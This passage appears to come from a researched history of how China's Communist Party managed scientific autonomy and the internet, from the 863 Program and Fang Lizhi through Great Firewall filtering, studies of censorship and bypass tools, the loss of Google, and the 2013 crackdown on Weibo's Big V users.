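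Chinese accounts of the 863 Program tend to claim too much. Liu says it laid a solid foundation for advances including crewed spacecraft, the J-20 fighter, high-speed rail and hybrid rice, but Chinese farmers were already growing hybrid rice in the 1970s, before the programme began in 1986. The first result Kankanews lists is a particle collider in Beijing, but its construction started in 1984. In 2001 the science ministry celebrated the programme's fifteenth anniversary with a large exhibition. The ministry was then seeking permission to continue the programme, and it got 15 billion yuan for the next five years.

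The evidence for a change in how China funds research is stronger. Later state programmes copied the early 863 procedures, and competition for grants gradually replaced the practice of dividing funds among departments. Zhi and Pearson think this change survived even as scientists lost the final say. They conclude that 863 narrowed the gap with advanced countries in its first phase, but they cannot show what the same scientists would have achieved with ordinary funding. After complaints of ineffectiveness and favouritism, the government merged the programme into a new one in 2016.

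### What scientists still could not do

On 30 March 1979, a year after promising scientists a free hand, Deng set the political limits of reform in *Uphold the Four Cardinal Principles* (Deng, 1979). The four principles were the socialist road, the dictatorship of the proletariat, the leadership of the Communist Party, and Marxism-Leninism and Mao Zedong Thought. The day before, Beijing police had arrested Wei Jingsheng, an electrician who had called for democracy as a "fifth modernisation" alongside the official four of agriculture, industry, defence, and science and technology. The principles later entered the constitution.

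In October 1983 Deng attacked "spiritual pollution", a loose term for Western and liberal ideas, and officials began a campaign against it. Unlike Mao in 1957, Zhao Ziyang and other leaders kept the campaign largely out of science and the economy, so it threatened writers and philosophers more than engineers. It faded within months.

Fang Lizhi tested the difference between scientific and political freedom more thoroughly than anyone else. When he published on cosmology in 1972, critics objected that an expanding universe implied that capitalism would keep expanding too. By 1984 he was vice president of the University of Science and Technology of China and could travel to conferences in Europe and America. In August 1986 Beijing hosted an international symposium on cosmology. Lerch thinks the authorities still disliked the subject, but they no longer stopped people from studying it.

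That December, students at Fang's university marched to demand a real choice of candidates in a local election. The authorities opened the nominations, and the protests spread. Lerch, who relies on Fang's memoir, says Fang urged the students to be careful. Fang had given speeches in favour of democracy that autumn, and Deng blamed him for the unrest. In January 1987 the Party expelled Fang on Deng's orders, and he and the university's president, Guan Weiyan, lost their posts.

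Instead of sending Fang to a farm again, the Party let him keep working as an astrophysicist, though under pressure to conform. Early in 1989 he wrote to Deng asking for an amnesty for political prisoners. The authorities later called the letter a main cause of the student protests. After the army crushed the protests on 3–4 June, Fang and his wife, the physicist Li Shuxian, took refuge in the American embassy. They stayed for more than a year before the government let them leave the country. Wan Runnan, the founder of Stone, had supported the students and fled to France.

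The government issued the rules that put scientists in charge of 863's money in the same year that it punished Fang. The scientists kept that power through the crackdown of 1989 and lost much of it in 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed and the leadership had turned its attention to commercial products. Scientists' professional autonomy evidently did not have to rise and fall with political freedom. A member of an 863 committee could refuse a ministry's project even when it was unsafe to say in public that the Party should face an election.

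### Was 863 a loosening?

The programme's origins make it look like a continuation of the weapons effort. In *China's Techno-Warriors*, Feigenbaum (2003) traces a military approach to development that outlasted Mao. He notes that in 1987 the missile scientist Qian Xuesen told colleagues to prepare for a century of "intellectual warfare". According to Xinmin Weekly (2019), Zhu Guangya, a leader of the atomic bomb project, was in overall charge of 863. A US House Select Committee later discussed the programme under a heading about importing technology for military use, though the committee was investigating Chinese acquisition of American technology and had reason to stress this aspect.

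Still, the programme had a substantial civilian side. Deng wanted it to combine military and civilian work and put civilian work first. Biotechnology was first on its list of fields, which surprised biologists, whose modern industry had still produced nothing in 1980.

Between 1986 and 1991, the 863 Program gave scientists more room by letting them make decisions about projects and money that ministries had previously made. The bomb makers of the 1960s had priority over everyone else, but they worked under orders on a weapon that Mao had chosen. The 863 committees could choose among competing projects, though only within fields that the Politburo had approved.

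The leadership took little political risk in allowing this. It was handing money to a small number of experts, many of whom had kept its military secrets for decades, and it could take the power back by changing a few words in a regulation. Ministry officials lost the most, and officials later recovered the control. Zhi and Pearson connect the change to the end of the Cold War, which made catching up in defence technology less urgent. The dates fit, but the ministry also had its own reasons to want a growing budget, and a new foreign threat might not have stopped it.

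## How the internet was promoted and filtered at the same time

The internet was harder for the Party to control than the 863 Program, because millions of people would use it and no personnel department could vet them all. China's leaders wanted the internet anyway, and they began writing rules for it before most Chinese people could go online.

### One network with a few exits

In 1993 the government launched the "Golden" projects to computerise the management of the economy. Golden Bridge was a national data network, Golden Customs linked foreign-trade offices, and Golden Card promoted electronic payment. Central officials had long depended on statistics from local officials who had reasons to falsify them, and hoped instead to get figures directly from customs posts and banks. Some of the early enthusiasm for networks therefore came from a wish for more control, over officials more than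 citizens.

Scientists made China's first full connection to the internet on 20 April 1994, when a network that the Chinese Academy of Sciences ran with Peking and Tsinghua universities opened a line to the United States. The line carried 64 kilobits per second, roughly the speed of a later home modem.

Two months earlier, the State Council had issued its *Regulations of the People's Republic of China for Safety Protection* (1994), which put the police in charge of computer security. The first article lists protecting computer systems and promoting "the application and development of computers" as joint aims. Chinese regulations often open with similar language, so the wording is weak evidence of a plan. The date is better evidence, because the police received their mandate before the country had a full internet connection.

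The telecommunications authorities began selling internet accounts to the public in 1995. In January 1996 a cabinet meeting under Premier Li Peng renewed its provisional approval for links abroad and adopted draft rules for them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *China Tries to Filter Internet's Content*. Officials would not show reporters the draft. On 1 February the State Council published the final version, the *Provisional Management Regulations for the International Connection of Computer Information Networks* (1996), usually called Order 195.

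Order 195 arranged the Chinese internet in tiers. Users had to connect through a local access network, which had to connect through one of a few larger networks. The posts ministry, the electronics ministry, the education commission and the Academy of Sciences ran the existing larger networks. Those networks could reach foreign countries only through channels that the posts ministry provided, and nobody else was allowed to set up an international link. The police could disconnect anyone who broke these rules and fine them up to 15,000 yuan, more than two years' pay for an average urban worker.

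Only one article of the order is about content. It bans pornography, leaks of state secrets, and information that disturbs public order, but doesn't define the last. Most of the rest is about who may connect and through whom. Any lawful enterprise or public institution with suitable equipment, trained staff and security rules could apply to run an access network, so the government could add users almost without limit and still know where their foreign traffic would cross the border.

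In February 1996 the public security ministry also tried a more direct method, ordering all internet users to register with the police within 30 days, as the Los Angeles Times' *China Orders Net Users to Register With Police* reports. This was feasible only while there were few users. In December 1997 the ministry's *Regulations for the Protection and Management of the International Networking* banned a much longer list of content, including incitement to overthrow the government or the socialist system.

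### Making companies answer for their users

By 2000 users were publishing too much for officials to read. That September the State Council issued Order 292, on internet information services, which made internet companies do most of the monitoring. Commercial websites needed a licence, and their operators had to keep out nine kinds of material, including anything that harmed the nation's honour, spread rumours or undermined national unity. Operators who found such material had to stop transmitting it, keep a record and report it. They also had to keep records of their sites' content for 60 days and give them to the authorities on request.

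The vagueness of the list made it more effective. A company that could lose its licence over a rumour had reason to delete anything that might count as one. The businesses that profited from the traffic also had to pay for the staff and software needed to censor it. The regulator later applied the same principle to chatbots.

Foreign companies in China had the same obligations. In 2004 the police asked Yahoo's Chinese operation for the account records of Shi Tao, a journalist who had emailed a propaganda directive to a website abroad. Yahoo supplied them, and a court sentenced him to ten years in prison.

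These rules did not scare off investors. Three Chinese web portals, Sina, NetEase and Sohu, listed their shares on the American Nasdaq exchange in the months before Order 292 appeared, and all three survived it. Throughout the first decade, expansion and control came in the same years:

| Years | Expansion | Control |
|---|---|---|
| 1993–1995 | The Golden projects begin; China connects fully; the public can buy accounts | The police take charge of computer security |
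| 1996–1997 | Users reach 620,000 by October 1997 | Order 195 limits foreign links; the police list banned content |
| 1998–1999 | Founders start Tencent and Alibaba | The police plan the Golden Shield |
| 2000 | Baidu opens; users pass 20 million | Order 292 makes companies responsible for content |
| 2001–2005 | Users pass 100 million | The state expands automatic filtering at the border |

### Two systems that people confuse

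The Golden Shield is a police information system built mainly to identify and track people inside China. The public security ministry began planning it in 1998 and building it in earnest in 2003. It connected police stations to each other and to databases of residents, criminal records and vehicles, so that an officer in one province could look up a person from another. It also helped the police investigate what people did online.

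The Great Firewall filters internet traffic crossing China's border. A 1997 *Wired* article by Geremie Barmé and Sang Ye popularised the name. Fang Binxing, a computer scientist who led the national centre for network emergencies, directed much of its early development. The centre was under the information industry ministry, not the police.

The Firewall makes it harder for people to read the foreign press, which is a different job from that of the Golden Shield, the police project that makes it easier to punish them for what they write. English-language writing often treats the Firewall as part of the Golden Shield. Chen and Yang (2018), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, call it a major part and say it has operated since 2003, but the authorities were already blocking about a hundred foreign websites in 1996, and they cut off Google for nearly two weeks in 2002. Chinese officials rarely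 acknowledge that the Firewall exists, so outsiders cannot be sure how it is organised, though the police have certainly had a part in deciding what it blocks.

### How the filter works

Opening a foreign website from China takes several steps, and the filter can interfere with each. The computer first asks an online directory for the website's numerical address. Equipment near the border checks the request against a list of banned names and, if it finds a match, sends back a false address. This usually arrives before the true one, so the computer looks for the website in the wrong place.

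The filter can also block a website's numerical address. Routers at the border discard any traffic bound for an address on the blocklist. This takes little computing power, but many unrelated websites can share an address, so blocking one blocks them all.

In the third method, equipment inspects a copy of the traffic for banned terms or the names of banned sites. When it finds one, it sends the computers at both ends forged instructions to close the connection. Most web traffic is now encrypted, but the start of a connection usually still reveals which site the user wants.

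The filter inspects a copy of the traffic, so permitted traffic does not have to wait while it is checked, and engineers could expand the filter without halting the network. The blocking is also selective. During their 2015–2017 experiment, Chen and Yang counted 12 blocked sites among the world's 100 most visited and nine among the 20 leading news sites, including the BBC, Reuters and the New York Times.

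### Why a leaky filter is enough

Many people in China can get past the Firewall, and the authorities have never come close to stopping them all. In *Censored* (2018), the political scientist Margaret Roberts explains why this has done the Party so little harm. She divides censorship into fear, friction and flooding.

Fear is the threat of punishment. It works well on journalists and activists, whom the police can find, but it is expensive to use on everyone, and it shows people that the government has something to hide. Friction makes information take slightly more time, money or effort to reach, as when a page will not load or a search omits a result. Most people who find a website slow go to another without feeling censored. Flooding buries unwelcome news under other material. Roberts and two colleagues estimated in 2017 that the Chinese government fabricated about 448 million social media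 posts a year, most of which praised the country or changed the subject instead of arguing with critics.

In Roberts's account, the authorities use fear mainly against people with an audience, and friction and flooding on everyone else. Chen and Yang quote her as saying that the government concentrates on "gatekeepers of information, rather than individuals". They found no case of anyone being charged merely for reading a blocked website, although people had been taken to court for spreading such material widely.

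Friction fails when people notice it. In September 2014 the authorities suddenly blocked Instagram. William Hobbs and Roberts found that many of its users then got tools to bypass the filter and used them to visit other blocked sites, including Twitter, for the first time. These users had not looked for politics online until officials blocked a service they used every day.

Chen and Yang tested what happens when people can easily get past the filter. In November 2015 they recruited 1,807 undergraduates at two Beijing universities, most of them at one of the country's best. They set aside 331 who already had tools for getting past the filter and gave a random two thirds of the rest free access to the uncensored internet for 18 months, through a service that normally cost $25 a month.

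Chen and Yang also encouraged some of these students to read foreign news. For two months the students received newsletters about blocked news sites. For another two months they took quizzes that paid $2.50 for each correct answer, and they could find the answers on the front page of the New York Times' Chinese edition. Some students without free access received the same material, so that the study could separate the effect of encouragement from the effect of access. By the final survey in April 2017, 1,372 students remained.

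Free uncensored access by itself changed very little. Only 53 per cent of the students who got it without encouragement activated it, even after six reminders. By comparison, 86 per cent of the students who won a subscription to a Chinese video service in the researchers' raffle activated it within a week. The students who used their uncensored access spent over an hour a day on foreign websites, about half of it on Google, YouTube, Facebook and Twitter, but fewer than 5 per cent of them read foreign news regularly.

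The quizzes had a lasting effect. Students with both access and encouragement spent 5.6 minutes a week on the New York Times while the payments continued, and they kept up most of that reading in the 14 months after the payments ended. When the free access ran out, about 23 per cent of these newly exposed students paid to keep it.

Their opinions changed as well. SCCEI's *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?* reports that they trusted the Chinese government 21 per cent less than students without exposure did, and were 64 per cent more likely to plan on graduate school abroad. They also expected slower economic growth. Across all the measures, a few minutes of reading a week over a year and a half moved the typical student modestly, from the 47th to the 55th percentile of the group.

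The news did not spread far among students. When a student who read foreign news knew about a sensitive event, a roommate's chance of correctly answering a question about it rose by 12.7 percentage points. In a simple model of the student population, Chen and Yang found that the news would not reach most students, even if many more of them had access. If every student also got the encouragement, almost everyone would eventually learn it. David Yang's advice to opponents of censorship, quoted by the American Economic Association, was "We need to tell people where to look."

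The experiment supports Roberts's view that the Party can leave holes in the filter at little risk. But if friction were all that stopped these students from reading foreign news, free and fast access should have had more effect. Chen and Yang think the students undervalued foreign news because they had never read it, which would make their lack of interest partly a result of censorship. Chen and Yang doubt that fear was the main obstacle, because most of the students who used the service were willing to visit pornographic sites on it even though they knew the researchers recorded their browsing.

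Low demand may be less general than the experiment suggests. At the better university, 22 per cent of students had already bypassed the filter and were not part of the random assignment, so Chen and Yang measured interest only among those who had not. The experiment also took place in a fairly calm period, and demand for foreign news could be very different during an epidemic or a banking panic, when people have urgent reasons to doubt what officials tell them.

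### What China lost with Google

Google opened a censored Chinese search page in 2006. By the end of 2009, Google had 40 per cent of the Chinese search market and Baidu had 58 per cent. In January 2010, after hackers in China had broken into its systems and the email accounts of human rights activists, Google announced that it would stop censoring its results. *Information Accessibility and Knowledge Creation* (Hussinger and Palladini, 2024) reports that Google closed the Chinese search page in March and redirected its users to uncensored pages in Hong Kong, which the authorities blocked a week later, and that Google stopped the redirection at the end of June.

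The Party had required Google to censor its results but had not required it to leave, and Microsoft's search engine, Bing, accepted the same condition and stayed. But the Party did block Google's Hong Kong pages, which hurt Chinese researchers. In a survey of nearly 800 of them by the journal *Nature* shortly before Google left, more than 80 per cent said they used Google to find academic papers.

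Hussinger and Palladini compared economists in mainland China with those in Taiwan and Hong Kong, before and after 2010. Economists need little equipment and publish mainly in journals, so a change in their access to information should show up clearly in their output. Mainland economists' output fell by about 28 per cent relative to that of economists in Taiwan and Hong Kong, and their citations fell by about 30 per cent. Those with foreign co-authors lost less, presumably because their co-authors told them about new work. The most cited quarter lost nearly 40 per cent of their output.

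Filtering also hurt inventors. Yanfeng Zheng and Wang studied the complete block of Google's services that began on 1 June 2014, comparing US patent filings by inventors in China with similar filings by inventors in Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Hong Kong and Singapore. After the block, inventors in China drew on knowledge closer to what they already knew, and their inventions were worth less. The technical literature was still online, but Zheng and Wang think Google had helped people find and absorb unfamiliar ideas, which a list of known databases could not do.

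Kong, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Information Accessibility and Corporate Innovation*, found a large and persistent drop in innovation at Chinese companies that relied on foreign knowledge. Those companies also cited fewer foreign patents. Shareholders were harmed too. Wang, Yu and Zhang (2020), in *Panda Games*, report that after Google left, when investors found it harder to check annual reports, Chinese companies with business abroad made theirs more positive and insiders sold shares at higher prices.

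These studies agree on the direction of the effect but disagree about when China lost Google. Hussinger and Palladini use 2010, while Zheng and Wang treat Google as less popular but still available from 2010 to 2014. If economists could still reach Google in those years, losing it can hardly explain a fall of 28 per cent, but if they could not, inventors had little left to lose in 2014. Both comparisons would also include the effects of any other change that affected the mainland but not its neighbours, such as new rules for promotion at universities. The 28 per cent estimate suggests that losing Google did damage, but it does not reliably measure how much.

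Chinese science as a whole grew quickly in these years, so the filter slowed researchers without stopping them. Scientists complained openly about it. At one conference, Xi Jinping told scientists to make China one of the world's most innovative countries by 2020. China Digital Times quotes a scientist there who then told the newspaper China Science Daily that it was hard to lead the world without knowing what other countries had achieved.

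### Did the Firewall build China's internet industry?

The argument that censorship helped Chinese internet companies rests on what happened to their foreign competitors. The authorities blocked YouTube and Facebook in 2009 and Google's search pages the following year. Chinese companies gained the users of these sites, along with advertising revenue and data they could use to improve their own services. By 2017 the ten most visited websites in China were all Chinese. Chen and Yang count five domestic sites in the top ten in Taiwan, four in Hong Kong and three in South Korea. ITIF, a Washington think tank sympathetic to American industry, told the US government that Chinese censorship was a growing trade barrier and had cost Google and Amazon a good deal of business.

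But the leading Chinese companies were well established before those blocks. Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu were founded between 1998 and 2000, and Baidu was ahead of Google while both were available. The American auction site eBay lost its Chinese customers to Alibaba's Taobao because Taobao charged sellers nothing and suited local habits better, not because of the Firewall. In 2006 eBay handed its Chinese site to a local partner. ITIF counts every dollar of American sales in China as a dollar that Chinese firms do not make, but Chinese firms would have won some of the missing sales even in an open market.

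The filter blocked foreign news and platforms, but Chinese internet companies could still take foreign investment and hire engineers who had worked in California. Yahoo once owned about 40 per cent of Alibaba, and a South African media group was Tencent's largest shareholder.

The Firewall probably helped Chinese companies most in social networking and online video, because people use the sites that already have their friends or favourite programmes, which gives a foreign company with a worldwide audience a large advantage. It helped less in shopping and payments, which depend on warehouses, couriers and banks. China would very likely have had big internet companies without it, though fewer would have had the home market to themselves. Protecting these companies may not even have been the purpose, since officials blocked Facebook after deadly ethnic riots in Xinjiang in July 2009 rather than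 in response to a complaint from a Chinese competitor.

### What the Geedge documents showed

Until a large leak in September 2025, outsiders had learned almost everything they knew about the filter by testing it. The files came from Geedge Networks, a company whose chief scientist is Fang Binxing, and from MESA, a laboratory at the Academy of Sciences. Mingshi Wu's *Geedge & MESA Leak* describes more than 500 gigabytes of source code, work logs and internal messages. Global Voices' *How a Chinese company exports the Great Firewall to autocratic regimes* (2025) reports that journalists and human rights groups had already spent almost a year studying about 100,000 of the documents.

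The Academy ran the network that first connected China to the internet. Thirty years later, one of its institutes was helping to develop the filter's technology with Geedge, a company that sold it. The Jamestown Foundation's *Internet Censorship Tools Exported Along Belt and Road* describes Geedge's product as ready-made infrastructure for foreign governments. The Globe and Mail names Myanmar, Pakistan, Ethiopia and Kazakhstan among the customers.

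Geedge also worked for the governments of Xinjiang, Jiangsu and Fujian, which suggests that provinces now do some filtering of their own and that the state no longer inspects traffic only at the border. Local filtering is not entirely new, as Kong and colleagues had found that losing Google hurt companies more in regions with local web filters. In Xinjiang, where the authorities have imprisoned very large numbers of Uyghurs and other Muslims, the minutes of a 2024 meeting describe keeping people from getting round the controls as part of a "long-term struggle and technical confrontation".

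The files are better evidence of what Geedge built and sold than of how well its products worked. Researchers are still sorting through them. *Geedge Cases* (Sheffey, Zohaib and colleagues, 2026) extracted 6.9 million website names from the files and compared them with the lists that outsiders normally use to study censorship.

### Why a few control points were enough

China now has more than 1.1 billion internet users, and the 1996 rule, Order 195, still applies to them. The State Council has revised it twice, most recently in March 2024, and a company still needs official permission to sell international connections. The Party supervises the gateway operators and a limited number of large companies, all of which need its licences, so it has never had to supervise each user individually.

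The Party can also easily tighten or relax control points of this kind. In January 2013 the authorities blocked GitHub, an American site where programmers share code, and unblocked it within days, after Chinese programmers protested. Chen and Yang note that officials disrupt bypass tools during the annual session of the national legislature in March, a politically sensitive fortnight, and tolerate many of them for the rest of the year, probably because foreign businesses depend on them.

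The Party has gone much further when it thought filtering was not enough. After the July 2009 riots in Xinjiang, the authorities cut nearly all of the region off from the internet for about ten months. People there could reach a few approved local websites but could not send an email to Beijing. Doing the same to the whole country would have stopped much of its trade and research. Filtering at the gateways and deletion by the companies gave the Party most of the political protection it wanted while doing much less damage to both.

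## How Weibo was allowed to grow and then brought under discipline

Chinese microblogs such as Fanfou, Digu and Jiwai, which imitated Twitter by letting people post short public messages, had been running since 2007. *Why Does China Allow Freer Social Media* (Qin, Strömberg and Wu, 2017) recounts how the government blocked Twitter and shut most of the Chinese services after riots in Xinjiang in July 2009. That August, the web portal Sina launched Sina Weibo into an almost empty market.

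The government had more reason to trust Sina than to trust the start-ups. Sina could lose its licence, and it already employed people to remove forbidden material from its news pages and blogs, so Weibo had censors from the start. But Weibo let anyone follow anyone else and repost what they read. A stranger's message could reach millions in a few hours without a newspaper editor approving it first.

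Weibo had 50 million registered accounts in 2010 and over 500 million by the end of 2012, though many were inactive. The figures below are more realistic. One column shows the number of users of all Chinese microblogs, as counted by CNNIC, a government-linked body that surveys internet use. The other two come from Weibo's April 2014 prospectus.

| | All microblogs (CNNIC) | Weibo, monthly users | Weibo, daily users |
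|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2010 | 63 million | – | – |
| Mid-2011 | 195 million | – | – |
| End of 2011 | – | 72.9 million | 25.2 million |
| End of 2012 | about 309 million | 96.7 million | 45.1 million |
| End of 2013 | 281 million | 129.1 million | 61.4 million |

### The crash at Wenzhou

On the evening of 23 July 2011, a high-speed train ran into another on a viaduct near Wenzhou, in eastern China, killing 40 people. High-speed rail was a source of national pride, and the line from Beijing to Shanghai had opened only three weeks earlier. Passengers posted from the wreck before state media reported the crash.

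Propaganda officials told newspapers to follow the official version of events and to write about the rescue instead of the causes. After earlier accidents, those orders would have left people with little else to read, but this time Weibo users circulated pictures of excavators burying a damaged carriage beside the track and asked whether the railway ministry was hiding evidence. Rescuers then found a two-year-old girl alive in the wreckage after officials had said there were no more signs of life. The ministry's spokesman said at a press conference that burying the carriage had helped rescue machinery cross muddy ground. He added that he believed this whether or not other people did, and Weibo users turned the remark into a national joke.

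The censors were working throughout. *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (King, Pan and Roberts, 2013) cites an account of internet companies receiving orders to "track and censor critical postings" about the crash. But censors need time to find a post. A Weibo study cited by Qin and colleagues found that 30 per cent of deletions came within half an hour of posting and 90 per cent within a day. After the crash, people could copy a photograph thousands of times before anyone removed it.

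Premier Wen Jiabao visited the site five days after the crash and promised an open investigation. In December the investigators blamed faulty signalling equipment and poor management, and the government disciplined 54 officials. Weibo was probably not the only reason for this response. The leadership had already removed the railway minister for corruption in February, so the ministry had few defenders. But officials no longer had a day or two of silence in which to settle on a story.

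### What officials learned from posts

Such complaints were useful to central leaders. Local officials control the local press and many of the reports that reach Beijing, but they could not order Weibo to delete posts, because Sina was based in Beijing and answered to the central authorities.

Qin and colleagues tested how much an official could learn by reading Weibo. They used 13.2 billion posts from 2009 to 2013, by their estimate about 95 per cent of all posts on the service, and extracted 202 million that mentioned political or social subjects. Keyword searches for protests returned 2.5 million posts, and searches for violent clashes returned 382,000. When they read samples of a thousand, only about a third of the protest results and two fifths of the clash results were about such events. That implies roughly 800,000 posts about protests and 150,000 about clashes, subjects that outsiders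 had expected the censors to remove entirely.

They then checked whether posts gave warning of real events. An alarm that sounded whenever anyone in a city used a word connected with strikes would have given a day's notice of 115 of the 130 strikes on their list between 2010 and 2012. It would also have sounded on 30 per cent of all days across China's cities, almost always when no strike followed. Sorting out the false alarms by hand for the whole country over those three years would have taken only 2,080 hours, about one person's working year.

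In May 2013, people in Chengdu used Weibo to call for a Saturday demonstration against a chemical plant, which gave officials advance warning. The city declared the weekend to be working days and ordered students to attend school, and only a few hundred people protested. A similar protest in Kunming on the same day drew more than 10,000.

Posts were less useful for catching corrupt officials. Qin and colleagues compared 200 officials who later faced corruption charges with 480 similar officials who did not. Between seven and two months before the charge, officials in the first group appeared in an average of 3.9 posts mentioning corruption, and the others in 0.4. But 133 of the 200 had never appeared in such a post, so a few notorious officials must account for much of the difference. If Beijing had investigated everyone in the sample with at least one such post, 35 per cent of those investigated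 would have been officials who later faced charges, compared with 29 per cent if it had picked names from the sample at random.

Many users wrote as though Beijing was listening. One appealed to Xi Jinping and other leaders by name to punish local officials, and asked, "do you read our microblogs?" If leaders had deleted such appeals, they would have lost the information in them and some of the users' goodwill.

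Tolerating Weibo also carried a risk for the Party. Qin, Strömberg and Wu (2024), in *Social Media and Collective Action in China*, studied protests and strikes from 2009 to 2017 and found that Weibo helped them spread between cities despite censorship. An earlier version of the paper also found that protests spread between causes, for example from corruption to pollution. In 2017 the same researchers had expected social media to produce more small protests but fewer large ones that could threaten the regime. Their later evidence suggests that Weibo was more dangerous to the Party than they had thought, although a protest that reaches many cities is still far from a revolt.

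### What the censors removed

King and colleagues wanted to know which posts the Party would not tolerate. In the first half of 2011 they downloaded posts from 1,382 Chinese websites before censors had reached the posts, then checked repeatedly to see which had disappeared. They analysed a random sample of 127,283 posts across 85 topics and found that about 13 per cent had disappeared.

The researchers found 87 surges of discussion and identified the event behind each. If the event involved a protest, a crowd or someone who had organised protests before, the share of posts removed rose by an average of 27 percentage points. It fell slightly if the event was a new government policy or other news. In three cases connected with protest, censors deleted about 80 per cent of the posts, whether the posts attacked or defended the government. In three policy debates, including one on the one-child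 policy, they deleted about 10 per cent.

One of the most heavily censored subjects was a rumour that iodised salt protected people from radiation, which caused panic buying in Zhejiang province after the nuclear accident at Fukushima in Japan. The rumour was not about politics or the government, but it had sent crowds into the shops without official direction, and the censors removed it.

That study looked at blogs and discussion forums, not at Weibo. *Reverse-engineering Censorship in China* (King, Pan and Roberts, 2014) reports an experiment that included Weibo. Between April and July 2013, the researchers submitted 1,200 posts of their own to 100 sites. Posts about events such as a village land protest or a clash in Xinjiang were 20 to 40 percentage points more likely to disappear than posts about other news. Criticism of the government was no more likely to disappear than praise. Because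 the researchers wrote the posts and assigned them at random, the experiment provides stronger evidence than the first study.

The result does not establish a general rule that the Party permits criticism. *Dilemma of Criticism* compares King and colleagues' explanation with a rival one, that censors remove whatever threatens the Party's legitimacy. The fall of Bo Xilai fits the rival explanation better. The leadership dismissed Bo, a Politburo member, in March 2012, and Qin and colleagues found that censors then blocked all posts naming him for six months. When rumours of a coup spread, Sina turned off comments on Weibo for three days (AFP 2014), although no crowd had gathered. King and colleagues could reply that a split among leaders might have brought people onto the streets, but almost any political news might do that.

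The rules these studies uncovered also concerned posts, not the people who wrote them. The last round of the experiment ended on 4 July 2013, five weeks before the authorities began to act against people.

### August and September 2013

Weibo puts a "V" beside the names of users whose identity it has verified, and the most popular of them became known as Big Vs. On 10 August Lu Wei, who ran the State Internet Information Office, the forerunner of the CAC, met a group of Big Vs at the state television network. They agreed that nobody should cross "seven bottom lines" online, which were broad enough to cover nearly anything: the law, the socialist system, the national interest, citizens' legitimate rights, public order, morality and truth.

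On 19 August Xi Jinping, who had led the Party for nine months, spoke to a national conference on propaganda. The published report of the speech was fairly general, but in what appears to be a leaked transcript, he called the internet the main battlefield in the struggle over public opinion.

Four days later, Beijing police detained Charles Xue, a Chinese-American investor with some 12 million followers, on suspicion of paying for sex. In September state television showed him in custody, confessing that he had posted irresponsibly and had enjoyed the power his audience gave him. Because this confession was about his posting rather than prostitution, other well-known users could infer that the police had detained him for what he posted.

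The country's highest court and its state prosecution service published new guidance on online defamation on 9 September, effective the next day. Chinese law already allowed up to three years in prison for defamation in "serious" circumstances. According to the translation in China Law & Practice's *Legislation roundup* (2013), a defamatory post now met that test if people had viewed it 5,000 times or forwarded it 500 times, if the victim suffered a mental disorder or attempted suicide, or if the author had received an official penalty for defamation in the previous two years.

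The number of reposts measured how serious the original offence was. It did not make criminals of 500 people who had shared a post in good faith, so the headline of PBS NewsHour's *Retweets can earn prison time in China* (2013) is slightly misleading. The guidance was still very broad. Victims normally take defamation to court themselves, but China Daily (2015) mentions seven situations that count as serious harm to social order or the national interest, in which the state could prosecute by itself. According to MCLC's *China tightens grip on social media*, people who started rumours could also face a charge previously used against those who picked fights or damaged property.

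The thresholds did not protect anyone the state considered a real opponent. Dui Hua (2013), an American group that follows Chinese political prisoners, points out that the thresholds did not apply to inciting subversion. In 2009 a court had sentenced the writer Liu Xiaobo to 11 years in prison for that crime, citing seven articles, most of which had fewer than 800 hits.

In Human Rights Watch's *China* (2013), Sophie Richardson predicted that critics and whistleblowers would be the real targets. A case in Gansu province soon gave her prediction some support. Police in one county detained a 16-year-old boy who had questioned online how they were handling a man's death. Weibo users protested, the police released him within a week, and the county suspended its police chief. Beijing had valued Weibo because it exposed local officials, but the new guidance gave those officials a way to punish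 the people exposing them.

### Why a few arrests were enough

Hundreds of millions of people had Weibo accounts, but a few thousand of those accounts set the subjects that everyone else discussed. A complaint from an unknown villager usually reached few people unless someone like Xue reposted it. If Xue became cautious about what he reposted, the villager lost that audience even if the police never contacted the villager.

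The repost rule applied to all users but mainly affected influential ones. Almost any post by a celebrity would pass 500 reposts within minutes, a number an ordinary user might never reach. Users could not control how many people shared their posts, so the only safe course was to avoid doubtful subjects. Those with millions of followers also tended to have a company or a career to protect, and had already given Sina their real names. The rules had required all users to do this since March 2012, but three years later the companies had still not fully enforced the requirement.

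The authorities largely left ordinary users alone. Qin and colleagues found that people who wrote about clashes or corruption generally kept posting afterwards much as other users did, which suggests that Sina had not generally closed their accounts. As Margaret Roberts argues, the Party uses fear mainly against people with an audience. Prosecuting ordinary users would also have cut off the complaints that leaders wanted to read.

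### Fear or WeChat?

Qin and colleagues found that the number of posts on Weibo fell by about 30 per cent from 2012 to 2013. CNNIC reported that the number of microblog users fell by almost 28 million. Writers who blame the crackdown for Weibo's decline often cite falls like these.

Posting on Weibo also declined because people were moving their private conversations to WeChat, a fast-growing messaging app that Tencent had launched in 2011. The number of posts about clashes, protests, strikes and corruption hardly changed between the two years, although posts on such dangerous subjects should have fallen the most if fear had driven the decline. Most of the missing posts must therefore have been about other subjects, and Qin and colleagues conclude that personal chat had moved elsewhere.

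Their reasoning is sound but limited, because the campaign began more than seven months into 2013 and a total for the whole year might not show a sharp drop in the autumn. The total also gives a post by a student with 50 followers the same weight as one by Xue. If the Big Vs switched to holiday photographs while students kept complaining, the count would barely change even though the campaign had achieved its purpose.

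By Weibo's own count, however, its monthly users rose by a third in 2013. In its prospectus, Weibo suggested that rival microblogs might account for the decline that CNNIC found. Weibo was trying to sell shares at the time and admitted that its count included some false accounts, but daily use rose by about as much, and rivals such as Tencent's microblog did decline.

WeChat was therefore probably the main reason people posted less on Weibo in 2013, and the campaign was probably the main reason famous people wrote less about politics. The two changes may also have reinforced each other, because users who had become nervous about speaking in public could now talk to friends in private. The move to WeChat suited the Party because only an account's subscribers can see its posts there, which makes it harder to expose an official or gather a crowd of strangers.

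### What it cost the company

Advertisers evidently did not mind the Big Vs talking less about politics. Weibo's revenue rose from $65.9 million in 2012 to $188.3 million in 2013, and its loss shrank from $102.5 million to $38.1 million. Revenue rose again to $334.2 million in 2014 (Weibo, 2015).

In April 2014, Weibo listed on Nasdaq and raised $285.6 million. The $500 million in an earlier filing was used only to calculate a registration fee, according to China Daily (2014). Alibaba, already a large shareholder, bought 6 million of the 16.8 million shares on offer, so not all of the money came from outside investors.

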